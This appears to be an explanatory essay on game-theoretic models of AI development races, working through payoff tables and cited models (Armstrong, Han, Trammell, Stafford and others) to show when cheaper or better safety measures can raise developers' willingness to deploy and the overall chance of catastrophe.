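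At p = 16 percent, deploying makes A worse off by 10 if B holds and by 3.6 if B deploys. The same is true for B, so both hold and each expects a payoff of 50. Suppose safety researchers then cut p to 10 percent. Deploying now makes A better off by 5 if B holds and by 7.5 if B deploys, and the same is true for B, so both deploy. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster rises from zero to 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. Each developer expects to lose 47.5 from disaster, so its expected payoff falls from 50 to 2.5 even though the technology has become safer.

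The developers would lose less if each suffered only from its own accidents. At p = 10 percent, each would expect to lose 25 and keep the other 25. When the disaster is shared, each ignores the harm it does to its rival. A planner who wanted the best joint result would count that harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when to deploy, and its planner counts the loss from ruin twice because both players bear it.

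In this example, deploying is dominant when p is below 12 percent, and holding is dominant when p is 16 percent. Between 12 and about 13.9 percent, the game is a stag hunt. Further safety gains reverse the loss, as in the basic game. If p falls to 1 percent, both still deploy, but the chance of disaster is about 2 percent and each has an expected payoff of 45.

These figures depend on the accidents being independent. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead assumes that one unknown limit applies to everybody. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and a catastrophe strikes them all if the least restricted version passes the limit. A player who is more cautious than a rival then reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All players therefore choose the same level of restriction in any equilibrium where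 nobody randomises, and there is always one such equilibrium in which they choose no restrictions.

Polborn finds that players may accept extreme danger even if the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe. This happens when a small lead in strength almost guarantees victory. Each player can then become almost certain to win the prize by loosening its restrictions slightly more than the others, at little extra risk. When everyone reasons this way, no cautious level of restrictions is stable. In the simple game above, by contrast, both developers would hold back if the prize were small, unless p was also small.

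The two models also differ on the effect of extra developers. If ten developers each carry an independent 10 percent risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 65 percent. In Polborn's model, the risk depends only on the most reckless developer, and adding developers makes it less likely that slightly relaxing safety will change who wins. If the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, the danger is greatest with two developers.

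### Whose welfare counts?

Developers may be right that universal deployment harms them even when it benefits society. If b = 20, x = 10 and k = 25, each developer loses 5 when both deploy rather than hold, but each deployment gives outsiders 10, so social welfare rises by 10. An agreement to hold would help the developers at their users' expense, much as a cartel does.

Developers also sometimes disagree about whether universal deployment is better than none. Suppose a lone deployer wins 80 percent of the time, but A wins 70 percent of the time when both deploy. If deploying lowers a developer's payoff by 5, both still deploy, and A gets 65 while B gets 25. A prefers this to the 50 it would get if neither deployed, although the joint payoff falls from 100 to 90. Chwang considers athletes who would benefit from universal doping in this way. He replies that somebody else would have won each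 of their doping-won prizes under a ban, and that the harm done by the drugs should break the tie.

The next table uses the shared disaster with p = 10 percent again and adds invented effects on other people. Each running total includes the groups above it.

| Group | Gain if both deploy | Loss if disaster happens | Expected change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0 | 500 | −95 | −95 |
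| Users | 400 | 1,000 | +210 | +115 |
| Bystanders | 0 | 1,000 | −190 | −75 |
| Future people | 0 | 10,000 | −1,900 | −1,975 |

Universal deployment looks bad if we count only developers, good if we also count users, and bad again if we add bystanders. Counting future people makes it look far worse, but also makes further safety gains more valuable. If p falls to 1 percent, the total for all four groups is about +151. A policymaker who cares about future people could therefore oppose a safety improvement that lowers p only to 10 percent but welcome one that lowers it to 1 percent.

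*The AI Layoff Trap* assigns explicit weights to workers' income and owners' profits. In one example with seven firms, the formulas imply that competing firms automate 65 percent of tasks, while 35 percent would be best for their owners as a group. A planner who valued workers' income half as much as owners' profits would allow no automation. But this version of the model assumes that AI only cuts costs and doesn't make products better or more plentiful, so it leaves out much of what users might gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider the reverse case, in which displaced workers find better-paid jobs and spend more. Firms then automate too little, because each ignores most of the extra demand it creates.

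*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that developers may also accept more danger than the rest of humanity would, even if they care about their own survival. The paper therefore warns that spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe).

People who reject the developers' view of the risk can still disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He notes in the forum version that he has set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk, and that an overall judgment would have to include other factors. Haggstrom,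 in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and believes the race could kill him before he reaches 65, so he is not concerned only for people not yet born.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* asks who would be worse off if future generations were lost, since those people would never exist. Counting this loss may give future lives far more weight than the deaths a catastrophe would cause immediately. The paper argues that policy should follow the majority's view on this question, which may differ from the risk assessor's. In a race, however, developers decide whether to deploy, and their choice depends on how much weight they give to everyone else.

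## What if rivals would deploy without the safety measure?

So far, we have assumed that a developer holds if it finds the safety measure too expensive. But it could instead deploy without protection. Suppose each developer can hold, deploy unprotected and expect to lose u from its own accidents, or pay c for the safety measure and deploy protected. Protection reduces its expected loss from u to r. For now, assume that a protected system is just as competitive as an unprotected one.

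A developer that deploys will choose whichever version costs it less, so its private cost k is the smaller of u and r + c. As before, deploying is dominant when k is below aV, which is 30 in the running example.

Now let r be 10, and suppose an innovation cuts c from 25 to 8. Deploying with the safety measure then costs a developer 18 instead of 35. Outsiders lose 60 from each unprotected deployment and 10 from each protected one. The table shows the innovation's effects in two cases that differ only in u.

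| | u = 40 | u = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Private cost before | 35 | 20 |
| What both developers do before | Hold | Deploy unprotected |
| Each developer's payoff before | 50 | 30 |
| Outsiders' loss before | 0 | 120 |
| Private cost after | 18 | 18 |
| What both developers do after | Deploy protected | Deploy protected |
| Each developer's payoff after | 32 | 32 |
| Outsiders' loss after | 20 | 20 |

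The innovation leads to the same outcome in both worlds. But it lowers social welfare from 100 to 44 in the first and raises it from −60 to 44 in the second, because the developers were doing different things beforehand.

When u is above 30, the danger of an unprotected system deters the developers from deploying, and cheap protection removes that deterrent. When u is below 30, they deploy regardless of what protection costs, so making it cheaper can only replace unprotected systems with protected ones, not add deployers. That replacement benefits the developers as well as everyone else.

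The size of the reduction in c matters too. With u = 40, both developers start to deploy once c falls below 20. With u = 20, they don't switch to protection until c falls below 10, because they compare c only with what protection saves them and ignore the 50 it saves outsiders. If the innovation cut c only to 12, it would start a race with u = 40 but change nothing with u = 20.

A policymaker may not know which world applies. The full innovation causes a total loss of 56 in the first world and a total gain of 104 in the second, so it is worth having on average if the chance of being in the second is above 35 percent. Outsiders lose 20 in the first and gain 100 in the second, so the threshold for them alone is 17 percent. Each developer loses 18 in the first and gains 2 in the second, so the threshold for developers is 90 percent.

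Rivals may also differ from each other. Suppose u is 20 for A but 40 for B, perhaps because B has a reputation to lose. Before the innovation, A deploys unprotected and gets 60, B holds and gets 20, and outsiders lose 60. Afterwards both deploy protected, each gets 32, and outsiders lose 20. In this case cheaper safety intensifies the race, doubling the number of deployers, and leaves A worse off, but it raises social welfare from 20 to 44.

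Developers can often choose how capable a system to deploy, as well as whether to deploy it. When they can, a safety gain is least likely to be lost if companies already push performance as far as is practical. If they have been holding some performance back, only the largest safety improvements are sure to make the world safer, according to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

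In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell expects a small offset even from a developer close to its limit. The last bit of capability is worth almost nothing to such a developer, so even a slight danger makes it stop just short of the limit, and a safer system would let it go slightly further. The gain in the second world would therefore usually be somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

It may be hard to tell from costs and profits alone whether developers would hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of risk. Two pairs of firms with identical profits and risks could therefore behave differently, and we would have to look at what AI developers actually do.

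### When protection costs speed

Safety measures often take time or reduce performance rather than costing money. Suppose protection is free but slows a system down, so that if both developers deploy and only one protects its system, that developer's chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 1/2 − d. Assume also that r is still 10, u is still 20, and neither developer can hold. A developer that drops protection then gains 100d in expected prize and loses 10 more from accidents, whatever its rival does.

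If d is 0.15, both developers drop protection and get 30 each, although each would get 40 if both kept it. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but now the tempting choice is to skip safety. If researchers cut d to 0.05, both developers keep protection and get 40 each, and outsiders' loss falls from 120 to 20.

A speed penalty also differs from a price when every developer accepts it. If two developers each pay 8 for protection, both are 8 worse off, but if they slow down equally, they still have even chances of winning and are worse off only because of the delay itself.

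Gan estimates how much safety work could achieve while laboratories keep racing. In his model, computing power used for safety research isn't available for speed, and racing laboratories put 5 percent of their computing power into safety. If every laboratory had to put in 25 percent, his formula implies that they would accumulate safety knowledge about 62 percent faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. That is a large reduction, but the risk is only 4.1 percent when the laboratories coordinate on how fast to go. These figures come from his illustrative scenario, which assumes that racing is extremely dangerous.

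### A race in which every team builds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. With an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

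Suppose none of n teams knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than having a rival win, is worth e times the safety level to the team. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, lowering safety only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses full safety and the chance is zero.

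If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins. It sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, or at 1 if that is lower. The runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own safety further, but its AI would then be so dangerous that winning would be no better than losing. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster.

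The next table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1. It also covers a case in which each team knows only its own capability.

| µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets µ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. A higher µ means a team gives up a smaller share of its score to reach a given level of safety. If a new technique halves the speed a team must give up for each level of safety, µ doubles and the race moves down one row. The chance of disaster falls in every column until it reaches zero. So in this model, a safety measure that slows teams less never makes disaster more likely.

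This result depends on the assumptions that no team can hold and that full safety removes all the danger. A team without rivals would therefore build its AI at full safety and have no reason to wait for anything better. The model has no developers like those in the first world above, who hold because they would lose 35 even with a protected system. Its teams are like those in the second world, who will build something in any case and only decide how carefully.

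Roussel and colleagues build on this model but treat full safety as a decision to pause and let the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of a safe win. These changes make a mutual pause possible, and a measure that made racing safer could end that pause.

Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could do much about µ, which they thought depends largely on the technology. They suggested directing research towards approaches in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. They also found that lower enmity always reduces the risk and that more teams usually increase it. With µ = 1 and no information, halving the enmity between two teams cuts the risk from 50 percent to zero, while having five teams instead of two raises it from 50 percent to 80 percent.

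### Fast and unsafe, or slow and safe

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes many rounds of development. Safe play costs c per round. Unsafe play costs nothing and is s times as fast, but a team that always plays unsafe has a probability pᵣ of losing everything it earns. Each round brings in some income, which the teams share in proportion to their speed, and the first team to finish wins a large prize. This model also has no option to hold.

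Han and colleagues model a population of players who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever has earned more, instead of working out their best choices. Some players always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Over time, one of these behaviours usually takes over.

If the prize is much larger than the income and costs of each round, we can consider only the prize. The table shows average payoffs per round, scaled so that a team gets 1 when both teams play safe.

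| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team plays safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Team plays unsafe** | 2s(1 − pᵣ) | s(1 − pᵣ) |

An unsafe team that meets a safe one wins the whole prize instead of half, which explains the 2. It also needs fewer rounds to win, which multiplies its average prize per round by s.

Both teams do better if both play safe when s(1 − pᵣ) is less than 1, that is, when pᵣ is above 1 − 1/s. Copying spreads whichever behaviour earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe play averages 1/2 and unsafe play averages 3s(1 − pᵣ)/2, so safe play takes over only when pᵣ is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s).

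If unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, safe play is better for the teams and takes over. Below 0.33, unsafe play is better for them and takes over. Between the thresholds, the teams would do better if both played safe, but unsafe play takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is useful only there, at least when the race is short.

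Suppose a new measure makes unsafe play less risky, so that pᵣ falls from 0.85 to 0.6. At 0.85, the two payoffs from safe play add up to 1 and the two from unsafe play add up to 0.675, so safe play takes over. At 0.6, the payoffs from unsafe play add up to 1.8, so unsafe play takes over. Each team's payoff then falls from 1 to 0.6, and its chance of losing everything rises from zero to 60 percent. In Han and colleagues' calculations, safe strategies likewise dominated at a risk of 0.9 and unsafe play dominated at 0.6. A much larger improvement would reverse the loss. If pᵣ fell to 0.2, both teams would still play unsafe, but each would get 1.2.

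The same thing can happen in the three-choice game if u falls instead of c. Suppose u is 40 and c is already 8, so both developers deploy with protection. A new backup system then helps developers recover quickly from their own failures, which cuts u to 15 but does nothing for their customers. Both developers drop protection, because each now loses 15 without it, compared with 18 with it. Each gains 3, while outsiders' loss rises from 20 to 120. A measure that reduces developers' own losses from deploying without protection can therefore undo the benefit of cheap protection.

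### Does the price of safety matter in this race?

The price of safety, c, drops out of the thresholds 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s) only because the prize, spread over the rounds of the race, is assumed to be much larger than both c and the income from each round.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler version of the payoffs that makes this easy to check. With a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds, an income of 4 per round to share, s = 1.5 and c = 1, safe play takes over when pᵣ is above 0.78, as the short formula predicts. Raising c to 10, which adds up to a tenth of the prize over the whole race, raises the threshold to 0.85. So if pᵣ is 0.8, cutting c from 10 to 1 switches the teams from unsafe to safe play. Making safe play cheaper therefore has the opposite effect to making unsafe play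 less dangerous.

The cost of safety matters even more in a very long race, because the prize is too distant to influence each round. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), the formula for this case does contain that cost, c. It gives the level of risk above which players who always play safe prevail over those who never do. With the same income and speed, halving c from 1 to 0.5 lowers that level from 0.64 to 0.41. In a long race, safe play may also take over at levels of risk where the teams would earn more by playing unsafe, so the policy problem can reverse.

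### How far the thresholds can be trusted

Two teams that reasoned about their choices would behave a little differently from players who copy whoever is succeeding. In the payoff table, unsafe play is dominant when pᵣ is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 if s is 1.5. Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The fall in pᵣ from 0.85 to 0.6 therefore turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each team does better by playing unsafe even if it trusts the other to play safe.

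The lower threshold is less robust, because it depends on averaging payoffs over rounds. This treats a prize won in two thirds as many rounds as worth one and a half times as much, as if the teams could immediately start another equally valuable race. If there is only one prize and its date doesn't matter, two unsafe teams expect to win less than two safe teams at any risk above zero, so there is no range in which unsafe play is better for both. The upper threshold becomes 2/3 whatever the value of s, so a fall in risk from 0.85 to 0.6 would still lead the teams to switch to unsafe play.

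Han and colleagues also let a disaster destroy some or all of a safe rival's earnings. In a short race this doesn't change either threshold, because a safe team that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little else to lose. But the payoffs exclude harm to people outside the race, so unsafe play that harms them can be bad for society even when pᵣ is below 0.33.

Later versions of the model predict a similarly sharp change. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which also tested the game on people, adds players who start with unsafe play and then respond to their rival's moves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that in a model of this kind, predicted unsafe play falls from 98 percent at medium risk to 1.9 percent at high risk.

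The change can be smaller depending on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed the players on networks, where each raced only against its neighbours. Arranging them in a regular grid made almost no difference, but when a few players had far more connections than the rest, unsafe play became less common at almost every combination of speed and risk.

The upper threshold also rises with the number of teams in each race, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe team that will win. With N teams, it is 1 − 1/(NHs), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. If s is 1.5, this is 0.88 for three teams and 0.94 for five, while the lower threshold stays at 0.33. Three teams would already play unsafe at a risk of 0.85, so a fall to 0.6 would make their race less dangerous without changing how they play.

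## Can a safety improvement raise the total chance of disaster?

In most of the games so far, the risky capability was fixed. If developers can choose how powerful a system to release, risk compensation can more than cancel a gain in safety, even for a developer without rivals.

### One developer without rivals

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell models a single laboratory that chooses a capability level C, which covers both how powerful its system is and how widely the laboratory deploys it. People outside the laboratory have already done an amount S of safety work. The system either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe, and the chance of survival is exp(−C/S). Survival is therefore certain at zero capability, less likely with more capability, and more likely with more safety work.

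The laboratory gets C + w if everyone survives and 0 if there is a catastrophe, where w is the value it places on life without the system. C is measured in units of capability that the laboratory values at 1 each, so C and w are on the same scale. The laboratory's expected payoff is therefore exp(−C/S)(C + w).

A small increase in capability raises the payoff from survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + w) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The laboratory does best where these rates are equal, at C = S − w, and deploys nothing if S is below w. Substituting C = S − w into the survival formula gives a survival chance of exp(−(1 − w/S)), which falls as S rises if w is positive.

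The table uses w = 1. The last two columns assume that the laboratory can't go beyond a capability of 9.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no cap | Survival, no cap | Capability, capped at 9 | Survival, capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 9 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.39 | 9 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.37 | 9 | 0.91 |

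Suppose S doubles. Each unit of capability now lowers the chance of survival by half as much, so the laboratory increases C until C + w has also doubled. Since w stays the same, C has to more than double. The ratio of C to S, which determines the chance of survival, therefore rises, and survival becomes less likely.

If w is 0, the laboratory considers life without the system as bad as the catastrophe. It then sets C equal to S, and the chance of survival is 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if w is negative, meaning the laboratory considers life without the system even worse than the catastrophe. With w = −1, the chance of survival is 0.14 at S = 1, 0.22 at S = 2 and 0.33 at S = 10.

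Safety work backfires even for a laboratory that values life without the system, because such a laboratory gives up more capability for safety and so has more to gain by relaxing when the danger falls. It is still more cautious at any given level of safety work. At S = 10, for example, the chance of survival is 0.41 if w is 1 and 0.61 if w is 5.

The laboratory always benefits when S rises. With w = 1, raising S from 1 to 2 increases its expected payoff from 1 to 1.21, although the chance of survival drops to 0.61. In the two-developer game, cheaper safety could leave both developers worse off by their own standards, but here the people made worse off are those with more at stake than the laboratory. Someone who gains as much from the system as the laboratory does, but values life without it at more than about 1.54, would prefer S to stay at 1.

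A commenter on the essay doubted that laboratory staff and outside safety researchers would make this trade very differently, and thought they mainly disagree about how large the risks are. Trammell expects their values to differ too, for example because some people want great results in the next few decades and others care mostly about the distant future.

Disagreement about the risk can greatly affect survival. If the laboratory always believes there is twice as much safety work as there really is, then with w = 1, survival falls from 0.37 at S = 1 to 0.22 at S = 2. Both figures are much lower than in the table, but more safety work still changes survival in the same direction. The result changes if the laboratory misjudges how much each improvement helps. If it treats S units of safety work as if they were only √S, survival falls no lower than 0.78, at S = 4, and recovers to 0.91 at S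 = 100 without any cap. If it treats S units as S², survival is only 0.22 at S = 2.

### Safety work as a price cut for capability

Trammell also describes the laboratory as a shopper who spends a budget on two goods, capability and survival. With an amount of safety work S, the most capability it can have at a chance of survival P is S × ln(1/P). At a 90 percent chance of survival, that maximum is about 1.05 when S = 10 and 2.1 when S = 20. Doubling S doubles the capability available at every level of survival, as halving the price of carrots doubles the number a shopper can buy with the same money.

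When carrots get cheaper, a shopper will probably buy more of them but may buy more or fewer potatoes. The shopper buys fewer potatoes if carrots are a good substitute for them, but spends some of the savings on more potatoes if the two go together in a stew. For the laboratory, a positive w makes capability and survival closer substitutes, so when capability becomes easier to obtain, the laboratory gives up some of its chance of survival for more capability.

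Trammell argues that safety work can't raise the chance of survival for a laboratory that deploys nothing, because that laboratory is already perfectly safe. The benefit of safety work therefore starts at zero and has to grow, at least on average, as capability increases. This means that safety work tends to increase, not reduce, the capability a laboratory must give up for a given gain in survival. The size of the effect depends on the survival formula. Another commenter objected that some useful AI systems pose no threat at all, whereas exp(−C/S) makes even the first bit of capability dangerous. Trammell offered 1 − C²/S as an alternative, in which the first bit is almost harmless. Safety work still backfires under this formula, but much less. With w = 1, survival is 0.89 at S = 1, 0.80 at S = 5 and 0.75 at S = 16, and it never falls below two thirds.

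The cap in the table reverses the effect because a laboratory that has reached it can't turn further safety into capability. As safety improves, the chance of survival therefore follows a U shape, falling until the laboratory reaches the cap and rising afterwards. Trammell considers this the usual pattern. His examples include heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol because its danger keeps most people away from it. He thinks heroin would probably cause more deaths than alcohol does now if it became exactly as safe as alcohol, although it would cause none if it became completely harmless.

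### Two states that can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that choose their capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, every team had to build its AI, and a safety measure that slowed teams less never made a disaster more likely. In Stafford and colleagues' race, the states can also wait until they understand the technology better.

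Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, the two states see each other's level and then decide at the same time whether to implement the technology, meaning build it and use it to seek a decisive advantage. A state can choose any version up to its knowledge level. If neither state wins or causes a disaster, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level before the next period.

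Full implementation means using the most capable version that a state's knowledge allows. Partial implementation means using the version one level below, which is less likely to succeed but safer, because the state understands it better. Before level 3, only a state at level 2 can implement partially, since a state at level 1 has nothing weaker to use. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't fail or cause a disaster. Waiting to reach level 3 could therefore remove all the danger, but the rival may win first.

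If the two states implement at different levels, the one with the more capable version goes first. The other goes only if the first attempt fizzles, meaning it neither wins nor causes a disaster. If they implement at the same level, each is equally likely to go first.

The payoffs are those of Armstrong and colleagues' race, each reduced by 1. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is again enmity, and both get −1 if either causes a disaster. Enmity is below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster. Stafford and colleagues also assign a penalty smaller than e to a race that never ends, but that can't happen if a state implements the technology once it has mastered it.

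In their charts, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and each has a 25 percent chance per period of moving up. A level 1 version fizzles half the time and a level 2 version 5 percent of the time. Partial implementation has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. If full implementation has a 20 percent chance, a leader with no active rival has these odds in a single period:

| | Wins | Causes a disaster | Fizzles |
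|---|---|---|---|
| Full implementation | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Partial implementation | 45% | 5% | 50% |

With an enmity of 0.3, the states' behaviour changes twice as full implementation becomes safer. When the risk of full implementation is above about 20 percent, neither state implements while one is ahead, and both implement partially if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the leader implements partially and the laggard waits, but both implement fully if the laggard catches up. Below about 17 percent, both implement fully at every stage.

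The next table shows the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster, calculated from the draft's equations for the same settings. When there is more than one equilibrium, the table uses the safest, as Stafford and colleagues do.

| Risk of full implementation | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.3 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 32% | 3.7% | 11.3% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
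| 19% | 9.6% | 20.3% |
| 16% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

Suppose enmity is 0.3 and safety researchers cut the risk of full implementation from 25 to 16 percent. The chance of disaster more than quadruples, from 3.7 to 17.1 percent. Further safety gains then lower the chance of disaster, but it is still above 3.7 percent when the risk of full implementation has fallen to 6 percent. The cut from 25 to 16 percent also leaves the states worse off by their own standards, raising the leader's expected loss from 0.10 to 0.18 and the laggard's from 0.27 to 0.41.

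The first change in behaviour comes from what would happen in a tie. If both states implement partially, each expects to lose about 0.22. A state that switches to full implementation goes first, and its expected loss is only slightly more than its own risk of causing a disaster. Switching isn't worthwhile when that risk is 25 percent, but it is at 19 percent, so both states would implement fully. This makes a tie worse for the leader, so it stops waiting and implements partially while it is still ahead.

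When the risk falls below 17 percent, the laggard starts to implement too, which changes the leader's choice. At 16 percent, if the laggard held back, the leader would expect to lose 0.11 by implementing partially and 0.17 by implementing fully. Once the laggard implements, these losses rise to 0.27 and 0.18. The leader then prefers full implementation because it can go first and probably end the race before the laggard has a chance to cause a disaster.

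Stafford and colleagues' Proposition 1 is a general result for states that are already tied, provided that partial implementation is safe enough and a level 1 version fizzles neither too often nor too rarely. They prove that the risk of full implementation then has a threshold. While the risk is at or above this threshold, the overall chance of disaster is constant. Just below it, the overall chance jumps to a higher level, then falls steadily as full implementation becomes safer. With an enmity of 0.3 and the settings above, the overall chance jumps from 8.7 percent to about 22 percent. The risk of full implementation has to fall below about 8.3 percent before the tied states are safer than they were at first. For a race with a leader and a laggard, the evidence for the same pattern comes from numerical calculations over a wide range of settings.

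Making partial implementation safer can lower or raise the total chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.3 and a full-implementation risk of 25 percent, both states wait for level 3 if partial implementation has an 8 percent risk, so there is no danger. If that risk falls to 5 percent, they stop waiting when tied, and the total chance of disaster rises to 3.7 percent. But if full implementation has a 19 percent risk, cutting the risk of partial implementation from 5 to 2 percent lowers the total chance from 9.6 to 3.2 percent, because tied states then choose partial instead of full implementation.

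### Why hostile rivals may gain more from safety

In the last table, higher enmity never makes the race safer, and Stafford and colleagues find the same throughout their model. When losing is worse, a state accepts more danger to avoid it. Raising enmity from 0.3 to 0.6 moves the two points where behaviour changes from about 17 and 20 percent to about 31 and 34 percent, and the peak chance of disaster rises from about 18 to about 33 percent.

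Yet safety improvements are more likely to lower the chance of disaster when rivals are hostile. At an enmity of 0.6, the cut from 25 to 16 percent lowers that chance from 26.7 to 17.1 percent, because the states would implement fully at either level of risk. At 0.3, the same cut removes a reason for the states to hold back. Similarly, if the single laboratory puts a low value on life without its system, it takes great risks at every level of safety, so safety work does less to increase them.

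The draft's other main finding is that a laggard can be more dangerous while it is behind than after it catches up. If losing is bad enough and a level 1 version has a good chance of winning, the laggard will gamble on full implementation. Once it has caught up, it can use an equally capable version more safely. Safety knowledge that also helps a laggard catch up could therefore make some races safer. But if the laggard was too weak to gamble, or not worried enough about losing, catching up could lead it to start implementing.

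Stafford and colleagues (2022) suggested that fully autonomous weapons could be a case of risk compensation. They said that the major military powers had held back from fielding these weapons for fear of civilian deaths or accidental escalation, and that partial advances in safety might persuade governments to deploy them while substantial risks remained.

### How far to trust the result

Choosing the safest equilibrium matters because it assumes that the states restrain themselves whenever restraint is possible. For example, two tied states with an enmity of 0.3 and a full-implementation risk of 25 percent are in a stag hunt, in which each expects to lose 0.22 if both implement partially and 0.37 if both implement fully. If the states don't trust each other, they may implement fully from the start, with a 26 percent chance of disaster. In that case, cutting the full-implementation risk to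 16 percent lowers the chance of disaster to 17 percent.

With one state ahead, the safety gain raises the overall chance of disaster from about 10 to 17 percent even if the states expect to implement fully once tied. The chance rises because at 25 percent the laggard waits in any case. So the increase is smaller than the table suggests, but it doesn't depend entirely on trust.

The analysis is also limited to strategies that are the same for both states, involve no randomising and depend only on the current knowledge levels. This excludes, for example, a promise to stay cautious as long as the other state does. Stafford and colleagues suggest future research on other kinds of strategy.

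Proposition 1 still holds with more than two states. It also holds if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, although a state then has no reason to act early just to stop its rival from causing one. If even level 3 remains dangerous, the overall chance of disaster still rises and then falls as the risk of full implementation increases.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* is a draft from November 2022 that Stafford and colleagues marked as preliminary. It may not have passed peer review, since its summary page at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, lists no journal, and Dafoe's own list of selected work doesn't include it. But lower risk also favours racing in Fudenberg and Koh's work, so the general pattern doesn't depend on this draft alone.

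### The performance ceiling

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model in which companies can vary performance gradually. A curve shows the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if no disaster happens. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, and companies can respond by moving along it towards higher performance.

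This movement stops at the performance ceiling, the point where further gains are too costly to be practical. Modeling Cooperation explains that safety breakthroughs may not improve total safety until alignment is cheap enough for companies to reach the ceiling.

A safety advance might raise the ceiling by helping researchers build more capable systems. In Trammell's laboratory example, safety work of S = 20 and a ceiling of 9 give a survival chance of 0.64. Doubling safety work to 40 raises survival to 0.80 if the ceiling stays at 9, but only to 0.74 if the ceiling rises to 12. If the ceiling also doubles, to 18, survival remains 0.64. Modeling Cooperation leaves a rising ceiling out of its model but expects it to offset less of the safety gain than is offset when companies operate far below the ceiling.

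The web app's model can also produce a net rise in risk, but Modeling Cooperation calls this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The result assumes that the safety improvement works at every level of performance and that performance determines the winner through a particular formula. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions quite restrictive.

A simpler race shows how much the formula for winning can matter. Two companies choose performance levels C₁ and C₂, each between 0 and 5, and the chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−(C₁ + C₂)/S). Each company gets 1 if it wins and there is no disaster, and 0 otherwise. The first company's chance of winning is its share of combined performance, C₁/(C₁ + C₂), under one rule and depends on the performance gap, as 1/2 + (C₁ − C₂)/20, under the other.

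| Safety work (S) | Chance of avoiding disaster, share rule | Chance of avoiding disaster, gap rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

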